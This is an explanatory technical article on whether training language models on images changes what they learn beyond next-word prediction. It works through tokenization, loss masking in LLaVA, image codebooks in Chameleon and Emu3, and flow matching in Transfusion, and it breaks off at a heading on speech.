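# Whether training on images changes what language models learn beyond predicting words

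## What next-word prediction is and what images change about it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that the piece that really came next becomes more probable. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are built on these models, which is why people often describe the assistants as next-word predictors.

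Many of these models now take in photographs, sound or video along with text, and some also produce them, which complicates describing them as next-word predictors. Training on photographs might teach a model something about kites or beaches that it would not have learned from text, or it might only teach the model to attach words to pictures, leaving its handling of plain text unchanged. Researchers have run experiments to find out which, but understanding them requires some detail on how the training works.

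In the late 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, formalized text prediction as a guessing game. A player guesses a passage one letter at a time and hears the right letter after each wrong guess. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes language model training as the same game played over billions of items, except that after each wrong guess the model's weights change to make the right answer more probable.

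### Tokens and embeddings

Jurafsky and Martin define a language model as a system that predicts the next word, but they call "word" a simplification. The model actually predicts the next token, which in a text model is a word or part of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens drawn from a fixed list, the vocabulary.

Byte-pair encoding is a popular way to build the list of tokens. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* (2026), a set of lecture slides, describes a version that starts from single characters. The algorithm counts every pair of neighboring tokens in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches a size the designers chose. If "t" and "h" appear together more often than any other pair, "th" joins the list, and "the" will probably follow soon. Common words tend to end up as single tokens, while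 rare words end up in pieces. In the sample vocabulary from the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a natural language processing course, "undoubtedly" is a single token, but "beeaaaach" is split into several.

A model's token vocabulary often looks little like a dictionary. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, examined the 200,000-token vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the roughly 72,000 entries they could match to Latin-alphabet words, some 39% looked like English words or meaningful parts of words. The vocabulary also contained lines of hyphens, strings of digits, and long Chinese phrases advertising lotteries and pornography. When they checked a list of 189,558 English base words against 38 other vocabularies, about two thirds of the words weren't tokens in any of them. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that the counts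 are rough, since their cleaning was heavy-handed and several of the vocabularies serve languages other than English. But the counts do show that the term "next-word" was never quite literal. The model assigns probabilities to entries on a list, and those entries don't have to be words, or even text.

The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. Its layers transform the whole sequence of embeddings and produce one score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends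 it to the sequence and runs the network again.

Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar numbers, so "sweet" lies nearer to "honey" and "candy" than to "soup". The layers operate on lists of numbers whatever their origin, so a list can also come from an image patch, which is a small square of a photograph.

### The loss and perplexity

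Training needs a measure of how badly the model did. For text this is the loss

L = −Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))

where x_i is the token at position i and p is the probability that the model gave it, given all the tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable one adds a lot. The probabilities given to all the wrong tokens enter only indirectly, through the fact that everything must add up to one.

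This example uses the sentence "The girl holds a kite", with each word as a single token and the final period left out. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability, given what came before | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| girl | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| holds | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| kite | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss for the sentence is 11.51, or 2.30 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, which here is 10. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.00001, and the fifth root of the inverse is also 10. Roughly, the model's predictions were as uncertain at each step as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

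"Kite" contributes most to the loss, as expected, because a girl can hold many things. During training, an algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. At every position, the model receives the real preceding tokens rather than its own predictions, so an early mistake doesn't carry over into later predictions.

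Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so it can differ between models that predict equally well. Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits "kite" into "k" and "ite", but the model gives the whole sentence the same probability as the first model did. The average now runs over six tokens instead of five, and perplexity drops from 10 to about 6.8 although the second model predicts the sentence no better. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer.

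### Input, training target and what the model learns

The phrase "next-word predictor" conflates three questions: what the model takes in, what it is trained to predict, and what it comes to represent or do as a result. In ordinary training on text, the first two have nearly the same answer, because each token is a target and then part of the input for later tokens. This makes it easy to assume that the third has the same answer too.

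Even without images, a model can take in text that it isn't being trained to predict. After the main phase of training, called pretraining, developers usually put a model through instruction tuning, which trains it on pairs of instructions and good responses. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a request to translate a Spanish sentence into English. The model receives the request and the Spanish sentence, but the loss covers only the tokens of the English answer, so the model isn't trained at this stage to predict the Spanish text.

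A photograph can take the place of the Spanish sentence. For example, a picture of a girl on a beach with a kite might have the caption "The girl holds a kite". The developers convert the picture into embeddings, put these before the caption, and use a loss mask to exclude the image positions from the loss. When the network receives the picture as well, the probability it assigns to "kite" might rise from 0.02 to 0.64. If the other four probabilities stay the same, the loss for the caption falls from 11.51 to 8.05 and the perplexity from 10 to 5. (In practice the picture would help with "girl" too.) To achieve that reduction across many captions, training has to produce weights that use the contents of a picture to predict words.

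Every target in this example is still a word, so "next-word predictor" describes the target correctly but the input incompletely. Other models are also trained to generate images, either by predicting discrete image codes or through flow matching, which works with continuous values. For these models, the phrase describes the targets incompletely too.

Neither case settles what the model learns, because a simple training target can require learning a lot. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of sentences with the last word missing. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, or at least a memory of the answer, and naming the author of "A Room of One's Own" takes knowledge of literature. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that approximately minimizing the next-token loss yields a model whose output, over a window of k tokens, cannot be distinguished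 from the training text by any recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step) of bounded size. Training on a one-step target can thus produce regularities that extend over many steps. The proof covers the model's output but doesn't show how the model produces it internally.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, makes a similar distinction. Lin, a psychologist, accepts that next-token prediction accurately describes the mechanism but objects to treating it as a complete account of what the systems are. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This is good evidence that the training target does not determine what a deployed system can do, but it is not evidence about learning, because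 the improvement came from the databases and the model's weights stayed the same. An experiment on what a model learns from images would therefore have to exclude tools or give the same ones to both models being compared.

Later stages of training change the target again. In preference alignment, the model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. Training makes the better response more probable and the worse one less so. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics, and receives a reward if the answer is correct. The objective is then a high score for the whole response, rather than a correct prediction of the next token in an existing document. Jurafsky and Martin still describe all of this as predicting tokens, which fits how the model produces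 its output but is less apt for the objective. Developers can apply these stages to models with or without image input, so a difference between a finished text-only assistant and a finished assistant with vision could come from the rewards rather than from training on images.

### What would show that images made a difference

Jurafsky and Martin write that vision or interaction with the world can make models more powerful by providing grounding, the connection between a model's words or internal states and the things they are about. They add that text alone is already remarkably useful. The claim about vision is plausible but harder to test than it looks. A model trained on photographs would be expected to describe photographs better than one trained without them, but that doesn't show whether it learned anything that carries over to language. A more informative test gives the same written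 questions, or the same unseen text, to two models whose training was identical except that one also had images. If their results differ by more than chance, the images changed what the model learned in a way that affects how it handles text.

Most available models are unsuitable for this comparison because developers commonly start with a finished language model and then adapt it to images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model already has extensive knowledge from its text training, which makes it hard to tell what it learned from the images. They therefore trained models from scratch under controlled conditions and measured, among other things, perplexity on held-out text.

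Training from scratch removes that problem but leaves others. When only one model sees images, it is unclear what counts as giving both the same training. Experimenters can give the second model all of the first model's text plus images, which increases its total training, or hold the total fixed, which reduces its text. Both designs are defensible, but they suit different questions. Captions are also text, so a model trained on captioned photographs has read millions of short descriptions that the text-only model has not. These descriptions could change its results even if the images had no effect. The cleanest comparison would give the captions to both models.

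The choice of test can also hide an effect of images. Perplexity covers every token in a passage, and most tokens do not depend on how anything looks. Suppose that training on images doubled the probability of the right word at only 10 places in a passage of 1,000 tokens, such as words for colors and shapes. A perplexity of 10 would fall to about 9.93. An experimenter could easily dismiss that as noise, even though the model had improved a good deal on the words where one would expect vision to help. Written questions can test knowledge of appearance directly, but most questions in a general examination like MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas from medicine to law, do not. A null result on a text-only test is therefore evidence against an effect of images only to the extent that the test could have detected one. A reliable difference in either direction between models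 with otherwise equal training is evidence that the images changed what was learned.

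## Models that read images but predict only text

A developer can add images to a language model's input and still have it predict only text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, an early open-source assistant built this way. Far stronger models now exist, but LLaVA is a good example because it has few parts and its basic layout still appears in models from 2026.

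Liu and colleagues built LLaVA, an adapted model, by training a connection between the finished language model Vicuna and the finished vision network CLIP. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match photographs with their captions, so it had already learned from language, though not by predicting words.

### One image, step by step

Suppose the photograph of the girl with the kite is 224 by 224 pixels. The version of CLIP in LLaVA cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Since 224 / 14 = 16, the photograph becomes a grid of 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Each patch contains 196 pixels with three color values apiece, or 588 numbers.

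CLIP turns each patch into an embedding and runs all 256 through its layers, which mix information across the picture. The output vector for a patch of kite can therefore also reflect the sky around it or the string below.

These vectors are the wrong length for the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, a later version, CLIP's vectors have 1,024 numbers and the language model's embeddings have 5,120, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), which extends that version to a second language. A projection converts one length to the other:

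H_v = W · Z_v

Z_v stands for CLIP's vectors, W for a matrix of learned weights, and H_v for the result. A single matrix of this size has about 5.2 million weights, very few beside the billions in the language model. (*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes LLaVA's projection as a small network of several layers. The original paper used one matrix, and the rest of the argument works for either.)

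Larger images take up more positions. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels. Each image divides into 24 × 24 = 576 patches.

The projected vectors then join the question's embeddings in one sequence. The table below shows each word and the question mark as a separate token and omits the system message and speaker labels.

| Part of the sequence | Positions | Counts toward the loss |
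|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 256 | No |
| "What is the girl holding?" | 6 | No |
| "The girl holds a kite" | 5 | Yes |
| Marker for the end of the answer | 1 | Yes |

During training, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the opening question. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* feeds vectors from several layers of CLIP into several layers of the language model, not only at the bottom. Such designs change how visual information enters the model, but its output can still be text alone.

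### Why image tokens are not vocabulary tokens

Researchers usually call these vectors "visual tokens" or "image tokens". The name is convenient for counting, because each vector occupies one position in the sequence, as a text token does. The network looks up the embedding for a text token such as "kite" in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. CLIP and the projection instead calculate the image vectors from the pixels, so a slightly brighter photograph would produce slightly different numbers.

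The loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the right entry. When the target is a continuous vector, softmax has no entries to divide the probability among.

Digital images are discrete, like text, so a list of all possible patches exists in principle. But each patch has 588 color values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^1,416 possible patches, and no softmax could produce a score for each of them. The exact patch would also be a strange target, since the model would be marked wrong for choosing a different patch that looks identical to a person.

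Liu and colleagues describe part of their training as producing "a compatible visual tokenizer" for the language model. This is a fair description of the projection's role, except that a text tokenizer returns entries from a vocabulary and the projection does not. Shukor and Cord (2024) found in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* that image vectors remain easy to distinguish from text vectors inside the language model, so the projection does not translate the picture into words either.

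The network can also produce vocabulary scores at the image positions, because its final layer performs the same calculation at every position. At the 40th patch, for example, it might assign some probability to "kite" as the next token. But the next item is the 41st patch, which is not in the vocabulary, so there is no correct entry to compare the prediction with.

### The loss mask and the conditional objective

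Developers therefore use a loss mask to leave the image positions out. The remaining loss is

L = −Σ log p(x_i | image, earlier text)

where the sum runs only over the text tokens that the mask keeps. This is the ordinary text loss with one addition, the image to the right of the bar. In LLaVA, the mask keeps the assistant's answers and the markers that end them. In the kite example, that leaves 6 positions out of 268, or about 2%.

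The mask also excludes the question, as in ordinary instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues could have included the question in the loss because it consists of vocabulary tokens, but with only a text loss they had to exclude the image patches.

The image can reduce the loss only where the earlier text leaves the next word uncertain, and many words in LLaVA's training data were probably fairly easy to guess from that text. Liu and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that required some reasoning. GPT-4 was given captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects, but not the photographs. For a photograph of people loading a car in an underground garage, it wrote a question about the challenges they face and an answer about fitting in all the luggage. Once such an answer has mentioned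 the luggage and the car, a good language model could predict much of the rest without the photograph. The photograph still helps the model predict which objects are present and how many there are, but the loss is averaged over these words and many others.

### How a loss on words trains the processing of images

The mask removes the patches as targets but keeps them as inputs. The probability of "kite" depends on the image vectors, which depend on the projection, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change to the projection would affect the loss on "kite". This quantity, the gradient, exists even though nobody has specified what the image vectors should be.

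In a simplified example, suppose that CLIP describes the whole image with a single number, z = 2, and that the projection is a single weight, w = 0.5. The projected value is then h = w × z = 1. Suppose the model chooses only between "kite" and "ball", and h is the score for "kite" minus the score for "ball".

Softmax then gives "kite" a probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. Training uses this loss on a word to adjust w, a weight applied only to the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − 0.731) × 2, or about −0.54, so increasing w would reduce the loss. If the algorithm increases w by a tenth of the gradient's size, to 0.554, the probability of "kite" rises to 0.752 and the loss falls to 0.285.

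With 256 patches, the algorithm does this for every patch and adds up the results:

∂L/∂W = Σ_j (∂L/∂h_j) z_jᵀ

Here z_j is CLIP's vector for patch j, and h_j is that vector after projection. The first factor measures how the loss on the answer would change if h_j changed. The algorithm computes it by working backward through all the layers of the language model.

Developers choose how far the gradient goes and which weights it changes. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 pairs of images and captions and updated only W. They froze Vicuna's weights, so the gradient passed back through them without changing them. In the second, they used the 158,000 examples from GPT-4 and updated both W and Vicuna. They kept CLIP frozen throughout, so the text loss never changed the weights that do most of LLaVA's visual processing.

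The first stage shows that a system can learn to caption photographs without changing how it handles plain text. Training at this stage leaves every weight in Vicuna unchanged, and the projection is not used when a question comes without a picture. For such questions, the model's answer probabilities are therefore exactly the same as Vicuna's.

Shukor and Cord examined a range of such systems, in which a frozen language model received images, video or sound through a small trained mapping. In some of them, even the encoders had not previously been aligned with text. Because a language model can process images without any change to its own weights, good performance on images is weak evidence that they have changed the model's language.

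The second stage could produce such a change because it updates Vicuna's weights. (*From Pixels to Prompts* describes most of the language model as frozen in this stage too, but the original paper lists all the language model's weights as trainable.) If LLaVA then answered written questions differently from Vicuna, the cause could be the photographs or, as with captions, the new text that came with them.

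### Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that still uses LLaVA's layout of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The language model has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active for any given token. It takes some checking to tell whether the model was also trained, like LLaVA, to predict only text.

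The Kimi Team reports that it built K2.5's vision encoder by taking an existing vision network, SigLIP, and training it further on images and videos paired with text. For an earlier model, the team had included a contrastive loss, which rewards a network for telling matching pairs of images and texts from mismatched ones. For K2.5, it used only the loss on the text, given the image or video. The gradient from this loss updated the encoder over about a trillion tokens, so predicting text trained the main visual weights, unlike in LLaVA.

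The Kimi Team then trained the encoder and the language model jointly on another 15 trillion tokens. They describe gradients collecting at the encoder's output and then passing back through the encoder, so the loss still trains the visual weights. They are less explicit about which positions the loss covers. They list loss masking as a feature of their data-loading software, but that doesn't show which positions they masked. A text-only loss is by far the most likely, since the image inputs are continuous vectors and the language model has a text vocabulary. Because this is an inference from the design, K2.5 is firm evidence for the practice in the encoder stage but weaker evidence for it in the joint stage.

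The Kimi Team call K2.5 a native multimodal model, but its joint training on text and images began with a nearly finished version of Kimi K2, a language model pretrained on 15 trillion text tokens. Under the stricter definition of "native", which requires training on text and images together from the start, K2.5 is an adapted language model, though its adaptation was unusually long.

The Kimi Team also tested when to introduce images. In each of three training runs, a tenth of the total tokens were visual, but the team introduced them at the start, halfway through, or after 80% of the training. The models scored 45.5, 43.9 and 43.1 respectively on text tests of knowledge, and 58.5, 58.6 and 57.8 on text tests of reasoning. When the team introduced images late, text performance dropped at first and then recovered. The drop is good evidence that visual training disturbs weights that text also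 depends on. But every run included images, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the models handled text better than it would have without them.

Another result looks more favorable to training on images. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, K2.5's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%, and its scores on the text tests GPQA-Diamond and LongBench v2 rose by about two points each. The Kimi Team interpret this as transfer from vision to text. They may be right, but comparing scores before and after cannot separate the effect of the images from the effect of more reinforcement learning.

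### Native models without a vision encoder

A model can process images without a separate vision network. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes from scratch on text and images together. The largest had 3 billion active weights. A single layer converts each image patch directly into an embedding, and the network that processes the text does the rest.

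Their patches measure 32 by 32 pixels, so the 224-by-224 photograph would take up only 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Each patch contains 3,072 color values instead of 588. Each embedding that enters the network describes only one patch, because no earlier layers have combined information from different patches. The language model therefore has to learn that a diagonal edge in one patch continues in the next.

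Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *More Than Seeing*, a follow-up by largely the same group, that they calculate the loss only at text tokens, so the model is not trained to predict image patches. They cite the earlier study for the same practice. They track a "text" loss and a "multimodal" loss, but the multimodal loss is the loss on the words in documents that contain images and includes no penalty for mispredicting the images themselves.

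The training set also contains more tokens than the model is scored on predicting. Wu and colleagues report 325 billion tokens, with 250 billion from text sources and 75 billion from documents with images. The 75 billion includes image patches, which the model takes as input but is never trained to predict.

A model trained natively in this way starts with no visual abilities, so it has to learn all of them from the text loss. LLaVA's training only had to connect CLIP's existing visual abilities to Vicuna. If detecting the string in the girl's hand makes "kite" more probable, training strengthens the weights that detect the string. The exact arrangement of the clouds behind her probably does not help predict any nearby word, in which case training does not push the model to represent it.

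### What is literally true of these models

LLaVA and the models by Wu and colleagues are trained to predict text from input that includes something other than language, and the same is very probably true of Kimi K2.5's joint training. These models can accurately be called next-token predictors if "token" means an entry in the text vocabulary, but they don't predict text from text alone, because the probability of each word can depend on pixels that no one ever described in writing.

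A text target can also contain more than prose. The Kimi Team trained their encoder to predict the coordinates of boxes around objects, written as digits. Their later training data pair screenshots with the code that produces them, including SVG, a format that stores a drawing as written instructions. To predict an SVG file from a picture of a triangle, a model has to produce the positions of the corners. The target is still a sequence of vocabulary tokens, but predicting it correctly depends more on shape and position than on what is usually called language.

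The description also applies only to particular stages of a system's training. CLIP had already learned to match images with captions before LLaVA used it. During K2.5's reinforcement learning, the output is still text, but the objective is no longer to predict it, and some of the rewards are geometric. For tasks that require outlining an object, K2.5 writes the corners of a polygon as text, a program fills in the polygon, and the reward depends on how well the filled area overlaps the object in the image.

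## Models that also predict images, sound or actions

LLaVA's loss leaves out the image patches because a continuous vector has no entry in the vocabulary. Developers who want a model to predict images too can convert each image into entries from a fixed list, so that the ordinary text loss applies, or keep the continuous vectors and add a separate loss for them. Both methods let one network write captions and make pictures, but the steps for making a picture are quite different in each.

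### Image codes

To turn images into codes, developers first train a separate network, the image tokenizer. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) describes the usual steps. An encoder converts the pixels into a grid of vectors, one for each small region. The tokenizer compares each vector with the entries in a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors, and keeps only the number of the nearest entry:

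code = the k for which ‖f − e_k‖² is smallest

Here f is the encoder's vector and e_k is entry k in the codebook. To recover a picture, the tokenizer looks up the entry for each code, and a decoder converts the resulting grid into pixels.

For example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the codebook has four entries: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), numbered 1 to 4. A patch showing part of a kite, with the vector (0.9, 0.2), is at a squared distance of 0.05 from entry 2 and at least 0.65 from the others, so it gets code 2. A slightly different patch at (0.8, 0.1) also gets code 2. Neither the decoder nor the language model can recover the difference between the two patches from the code.

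### Chameleon

Meta's Chameleon (2024) is a single network that predicts text and image codes in one sequence. Its training data contained about 10 trillion tokens. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Chameleon, reports that Chameleon's tokenizer converts a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192, and that its vocabulary has 65,536 entries including the image codes, which leaves 57,344 for text and special markers. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) gives the same resolution and codebook size.

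These figures limit how much information the model can get from an image. Since 8,192 is 2^13, each code takes 13 bits, and the whole image takes 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits, or 1,664 bytes. That is enough for about 1,664 characters of plain English text, less than a printed page. The raw pixels take 512 × 512 × 3 × 8 = 6,291,456 bits, about 473 times as many.

The ratio exaggerates the loss, because neighboring pixels are usually similar and even an ordinary image file is much smaller than the raw pixels. But the language model cannot distinguish between two photographs with the same codes. If the kite's string is too thin to change any of the codes, training on those codes cannot teach the model that the string is there.

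Once the image is a sequence of codes, the ordinary text loss applies to it unchanged. In LLaVA, only 6 of the 268 positions in the kite example counted toward the loss. In Chameleon's pretraining, the image codes count too, and they greatly outnumber the words. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 8,192 image codes would have a loss of 9.01 per code, or about 9,227 for the picture. The loss for the five-word caption was 11.51. Training brings the loss per code well below 9.01, but most of the training on such a pair still goes toward predicting the picture.

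A codebook makes it feasible to predict the exact answer, but the loss still ignores how closely a wrong answer resembles the right one. If the correct code decodes to a patch of sky, favoring a code for an almost identical patch produces the same loss as favoring a code for brick with the same confidence.

To make a picture, Chameleon predicts one code at a time, adding each to the sequence, until it has all 1,024. The decoder then converts them into pixels. The language model generates text the same way, so Chameleon is a next-token predictor, but the tokens it predicts for images are not words.

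### Emu3 and Emu3.5

Chameleon's images were not very good by the standards of specialized image generators, possibly because next-token prediction is a poor way to make images. A team at BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, argued against this explanation in *Emu3: Next-Token Prediction is All You Need* (2024). They trained a model with 8 billion weights from scratch on text, images and video, all represented as tokens. Its successor, described in *Emu3.5* (2025), has 34.1 billion weights and a much larger codebook.

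| Model | Codes for a 512 × 512 image | Codebook | Bits per image | Raw pixels ÷ codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 1,024 | 8,192 | 13,312 | 473 |
| Emu3 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 61,440 | 102 |
| Emu3.5 | 1,024 | 131,072 | 17,408 | 361 |

The number of codes matters more here than the size of the codebook. Doubling the codebook adds only one bit per code, while doubling the number of codes doubles the total number of bits. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) holds the number of codes fixed and varies only the codebook, because more codes also make sequences longer, which changes the training in other ways.

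While building a Swiss open model, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, tested the tokenizers from Emu3 and Emu3.5 by encoding and decoding 350 images with each and comparing the results with the originals. Emu3.5's tokenizer used a quarter as many codes, but its pictures scored 2.7 decibels lower on a standard measure of pixel accuracy. The largest losses were on charts, medical images and documents, where a small mark can change the meaning, so a model trained on the codes could miss more than the average suggests.

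In the Emu3 team's human evaluation of generated images, which used 100 prompts and three voters per prompt, Emu3 beat the image generator SDXL and was about level with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On DPG-Bench, which uses long and detailed prompts, Emu3 scored 80.6, against 74.7 for SDXL and 83.5 for DALL-E 3. On GenEval, another test of whether images match their prompts, it scored 0.66, against 0.55 for SDXL and 0.39 for Chameleon. However, Emu3 scored 0.66 after GPT-4V had expanded its short prompts, and the team does not mark the SDXL or Chameleon scores as using expanded prompts.

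Emu3 did worse on FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real photographs (lower is better). It scored 12.8, worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, at 9.93, but much better than Chameleon at 26.74. Chameleon had left in doubt whether predicting codes could compete with specialized methods. Overall, Emu3's results show that it can, but not that it is generally better.

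Emu3's training also used more than next-token prediction, although the paper's title says that is "all you need". BAAI trained the tokenizer with several other losses, which compare the reconstructed picture with the original. After pretraining, the team improved the image generator with preference training on pictures that people had ranked. In the first stage of post-training, they trained the version that answers questions about images to predict only text, not image codes. Emu3 beat a later version of LLaVA on average across 12 tests of image understanding, but it had first gone through this text-only stage, which used the same kind of target as LLaVA.

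Even in pretraining, the team reduced the weight of the image codes by half so that they would not dominate the loss. They kept this weight for Emu3.5, which they trained on about 13 trillion tokens. More than half of the training samples came from video frames interleaved with transcripts of the speech. The collection contained 63 million videos, or roughly 790 years of footage. Given some frames and what the speaker has said so far, the model had to predict the codes for later frames as well as the next words. (BAAI calls Emu3.5 "native", but like Kimi K2.5 it started from a finished language model, in this case Qwen3.)

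BAAI reports that Emu3.5 is comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at generating and editing images, and better at tasks that mix text and pictures in one answer. BAAI ran the comparison itself and used an automated judge to pick the better answers on the mixed tasks, so independent results would be useful.

Emu3.5 also shows that a model trained on next-token prediction can later be adapted to generate images another way. Predicting an image's thousands of codes one at a time is slow, so BAAI gave the finished model a short additional round of training, called Discrete Diffusion Adaptation. The model can then predict the codes in parallel, with each position drawing on all the others, while still writing text one token at a time. BAAI reports that this makes image generation about 20 times faster with no loss of quality.

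### Continuous values and flow matching

A codebook is necessary only if the loss requires a choice from a list. In *Transfusion*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained one network from scratch, keeping the text loss for words and using a different loss for images. They compressed each 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid of cells, with 8 continuous numbers per cell. They then grouped the cells in blocks of four, so each image took up 256 positions.

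Zhou and colleagues' method first compresses an image's 196,608 color values into a grid of 8,192 numbers, which can discard detail. They describe the method as having no information loss, which is true of the later step that replaces the codebook, because that step leaves the vectors unchanged.

The original Transfusion used a diffusion loss, which trains the network to predict the random noise added to an image so that the noise can be removed. Zhou and colleagues left flow matching, a closely related method, to future work, and several later systems have adopted it. *From Tokens to Trajectories* (2026) lists JanusFlow and Show-o2 as models that replaced their predecessors' discrete image prediction with flow matching. Tong and colleagues also used flow matching in the models they trained from scratch.

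In their version, z_0 stands for the vectors of the real image and ε for random noise of the same size. During training, an algorithm picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z_0

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the image. The straight path from one to the other has the direction z_0 − ε, which researchers call the velocity. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the context, such as a caption, and predicts the velocity. Its loss is the average squared error:

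L_flow = E ‖v(z_t, t, context) − (z_0 − ε)‖²

For example, suppose the real value is a single number, 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25, and the correct velocity is 2 − (−1) = 3. If the network predicts 2.5, the loss is 0.25. If it predicts 2.9, the loss is only 0.01. Unlike with codes, a wrong prediction has a lower loss the closer it is to the correct value.

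The mixture does not fully determine that the answer is 3, because other combinations of image and noise could have produced it. Squared error is lowest when the network predicts the average velocity over these possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. A caption that mentions a kite changes which images are likely, and therefore changes the average.

To make a picture, the system starts with pure noise, moves it a short distance along the predicted velocity and runs the network again on the result. Tong and colleagues use 25 steps. In the example, if the network predicted a velocity of 3 at every step, each step would add 0.12 and all 25 would take the value from −1 to 2. A separate decoder then converts the finished vectors into pixels.

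For training on both text and images, the developers add the two losses:

L = λ_text L_text + λ_flow L_flow

Tong and colleagues gave the text loss a weight of 1 and the image loss a weight of 3, while Zhou and colleagues used 1 and 5 with their diffusion loss. *InternVL-U* (2026) combines a next-token loss and a flow-matching loss in the same way. If the text loss is 2.30 and the flow loss is 0.25, weights of 1 and 3 give a total of 3.05. Developers choose the weights to keep training balanced. The weights don't measure how much images matter relative to text, because one loss is in log probabilities and the other in squared distances.

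Zhou and colleagues compared their method with Chameleon's recipe, using models of up to 7 billion weights and the same training data. The largest Transfusion model had an FID of 16.8, against 29.6 for the Chameleon recipe, and Transfusion needed only about 3% as much computation to reach the same FID. It also had lower text perplexity, 7.72 against 8.41 on one collection of web text. This is strong evidence against Chameleon's recipe, but weaker evidence against image codes in general. The Chameleon models had other changes to keep training stable, which had their own drawbacks, and Emu3 later produced much better pictures using codes.

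### Why making an image this way is not next-token prediction

While generating text, Transfusion can predict a special token that marks the start of an image. The system then switches to diffusion. It fills the image positions with noise, and the network updates them all together over a series of steps, overwriting the previous version each time. When the image is finished, the system adds an end marker and goes back to predicting text.

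During the image steps, the network revises every position at each step, so with 250 steps, as in Transfusion, it revises each of the 256 positions 250 times, whereas a language model writes each token only once. The network also doesn't produce the probabilities over a vocabulary that the text loss requires. There is no next position to predict, because every patch can draw on every other patch in the same image, including those below it and to its right.

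A model can choose from a list without going one position at a time, or the other way around. Show-o, an earlier version of Show-o2, uses image codes but fills them in by discrete diffusion rather than in order. The model in *STARFlow2* (2026) generates continuous image values instead of codes, but it does so in order, and as with text, each position can draw only on earlier ones.

| Systems, when making an image | Chooses from a fixed list | One position after another |
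|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Emu3 | Yes | Yes |
| Show-o, Emu3.5 in its fast mode | Yes | No |
| STARFlow2 | No | Yes |
| Transfusion, the models of Tong and colleagues | No | No |

Only the systems in the top row are next-token predictors throughout. One could reasonably say that the models of Tong and colleagues predict the next video frame, because each frame can draw on earlier frames but not later ones. But each prediction is then a whole picture, which the network still produces by removing noise.

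Text does not have to be generated by next-token prediction either. *Multimodal Flow* (2026) describes a model that treats both language and images as continuous values and generates both by flow. With the same data and training budget, it did better at image generation and visual understanding than a Transfusion-style model that shared its visual components. It produces fluent text without literally predicting the next word, but the design is experimental, and today's widely used assistants are not known to work this way.

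### Speech

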